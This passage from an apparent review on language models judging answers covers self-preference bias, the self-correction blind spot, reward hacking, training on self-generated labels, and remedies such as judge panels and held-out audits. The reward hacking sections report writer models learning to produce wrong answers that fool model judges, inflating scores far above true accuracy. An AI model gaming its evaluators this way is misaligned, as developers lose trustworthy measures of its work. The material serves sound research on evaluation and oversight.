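A judge might also let an error through because it wrote the text itself. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. When two models judged the same pairs of their summaries, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must have overrated its own summaries.

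The models could also partly recognise their own writing. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries increased their preference for those summaries roughly in proportion. In one test, the researchers put false author labels on the summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but on only one of the two sets of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

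A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. In mathematics, on pairs with only one right answer, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

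Both figures can be true because a strong model's own answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose that a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and that it votes for itself in all 96. In the other four, it votes for itself 86% of the time, or in about 3.4 pairs. Then 96 of its 99.4 votes for itself are correct, even though it misses most of its own errors.

Even when a judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may not be favouring itself, since a judge that can't solve a problem may struggle to recognise anyone's correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On factual and other multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better, compared with about 43% for the substitutes. So it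 did favour itself, although the comparison covers only 50 questions.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged their own weaker summaries more harshly than those of other models. These results depend on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were weaker.

The control shows why the judge casts bad votes but doesn't reduce their number. Disguising the author might help if the judge favours its own style, but a judge that can't solve the problem will accept wrong answers whoever wrote them.

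### Missing an error in its own reply

Models can also fail to correct an error in their own reply that they would correct in someone else's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. In the simplest test, "3" appears as the answer to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Llama corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

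Tsui planted errors like this in trivial questions and in longer mathematical solutions, then let 14 open models continue. None of them had special training in long reasoning. The measure is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 56% of errors in the user's message and 36% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of about 36%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct these errors but didn't.

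The blind spot seems to come partly from training data. Most answers in ordinary training collections contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while collections written by reasoning models contain many. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning-model collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

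Self-critique usually avoids this problem because the developer puts the finished answer into a new request. But this catches few of the errors that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may have come from false beliefs or been too difficult to spot.

### Learning what the judge misses

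If a judge approves a certain kind of wrong answer, any procedure that favours approved answers tends to produce more of that kind. Over-optimisation begins this way, and it can happen without training.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both edit 23 personal essays from college applications and score them out of ten, for five rounds. People scored the drafts using the same criteria. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both kept rising.

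The conversation between editor and judge seems to have caused much of this. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one draft at a time gave marks close to the human ones. When the judge and the editor saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and human marks rose over its later drafts.

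Choosing among answers can have the same effect. In one of Zhou's tests, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. With a single program per problem, its judgments overstated the pass rate by 20 percentage points. With the program it rated highest of the 16, the overstatement grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

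Training gives the writer more opportunity to find the judge's weak points. In Zhou's main experiment, described earlier, the judge ended up passing 94% of answers when only 20% were right. If *p* is the share of right answers, the amount by which a judge overstates accuracy is

$$\text{pass rate} - p = (1-p)(1-N) - p(1-T) \;\leq\; 1-p$$

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts right answers that fail. With *p* = 0.2, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 80 points, and the gap reached 74. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about nine points. The risk is therefore greatest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where a developer most needs a reliable judge.

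The new errors also fooled models that had no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, the pass rate outran accuracy in only three of five runs. A judge's weakness matters only if the writer's answers exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study, deliberately built biases into judges. When a judge favoured certain wording or answers that praised themselves, its scores kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off. The scores did not diverge in two other settings, possibly because the writer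 rarely produced what the judge favoured.

### When wrong labels cancel out

A model can learn a great deal from its own verdicts before training on them collapses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a model trained on its own judgements rose from about 30% to over 90% on GSM8K, nearly matching a copy trained on the true answers. Training collapsed only after it had continued for much longer, when the model's solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

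*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) helps explain how training can succeed despite wrong labels. Each training step combines the effects of many questions. Suppose 100 wrong labels each push the model's parameters by one unit. The pushes add up to 100 units if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. Correct labels tend to push in a common direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors but not shared ones.

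The researchers tested this with labels from majority votes, in which a model answers each question 16 times and its most common answer counts as correct. They compared the direction of the resulting training step with that of the step true labels would give. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means the step points away from the true one. All five models scored 1 within the margin of error. The table gives results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B.

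| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Agreement with true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some reversed by answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more reversed by answer length | 31% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. Reversing labels by length means marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The second and third rows have the same error rate, so the difference between them comes from whether the errors follow a common rule.

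Training on votes corrected some of another model's usual mistakes. Of 66 hard problems where its most common answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct most common answer after 20 steps of training on other problems. This is encouraging for reasoning, because a method learned on one problem can help solve another. Training on votes probably helps less with isolated facts, because a model that learns about one author learns little about another.

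Training on true labels still gave better final results. On 500 mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%. The study also covers votes rather than critiques or scores. A judge that rewards confident wording is more like the length rule, since it favours the same kind of answer on every question. One scoring model with such preferences still agreed with the true direction at 0.98, so they do little harm in a single training step, but the study didn't test such a judge over a full training run. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where misconceptions are widespread.

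### Three remedies and their costs

In the opening example, 180 false beliefs remained after the first reading. If a second judge, using a different model, rejected half of them, that would leave 90. But if each judge also independently rejected 10% of right answers, requiring both to approve would lose 19% of the right answers.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In Zhou's programming test, three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times as many as they would if their errors were independent. A panel gives even less protection when the writer is trained against it. After such training, Zhou's panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%. A panel of four models also failed to prevent the collapse on GSM8K.

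Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had more success by letting different models learn together. Three small models answered each question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The method used the final answer to determine how much each model should learn from its own attempt. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, without any true labels. The method requires running and training three models, and the gains levelled off with repetition.

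Judging an answer in several different ways may help more than asking the same question in different words. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute each answer and reject any it was unsure of, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

That worked because the model could solve 93% of these problems when it worked them out. If the model had learned something false, its own answer could match the wrong one, and the check would pass it. The method also requires a full solution for every check and answers short enough to compare. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programming solutions were mostly wrong, the method slightly increased the judge's overestimate of the pass rate.

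Tests, sources and human labels can catch errors that every available model would miss. Even a few can help. On GSM8K, true answers to 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

A developer can also set aside some questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judge and compare its pass rate with the true accuracy. With 200 questions, the margin of error on accuracy is at most about seven points, small enough to reveal gaps like those in Zhou's experiments. This audit can reveal a judge's errors but doesn't correct them, and someone still has to supply the answers. For open-ended writing, that can mean hiring people, as Pan and colleagues did when they recruited 23 graders at $25 an hour to mark the essays in their study.
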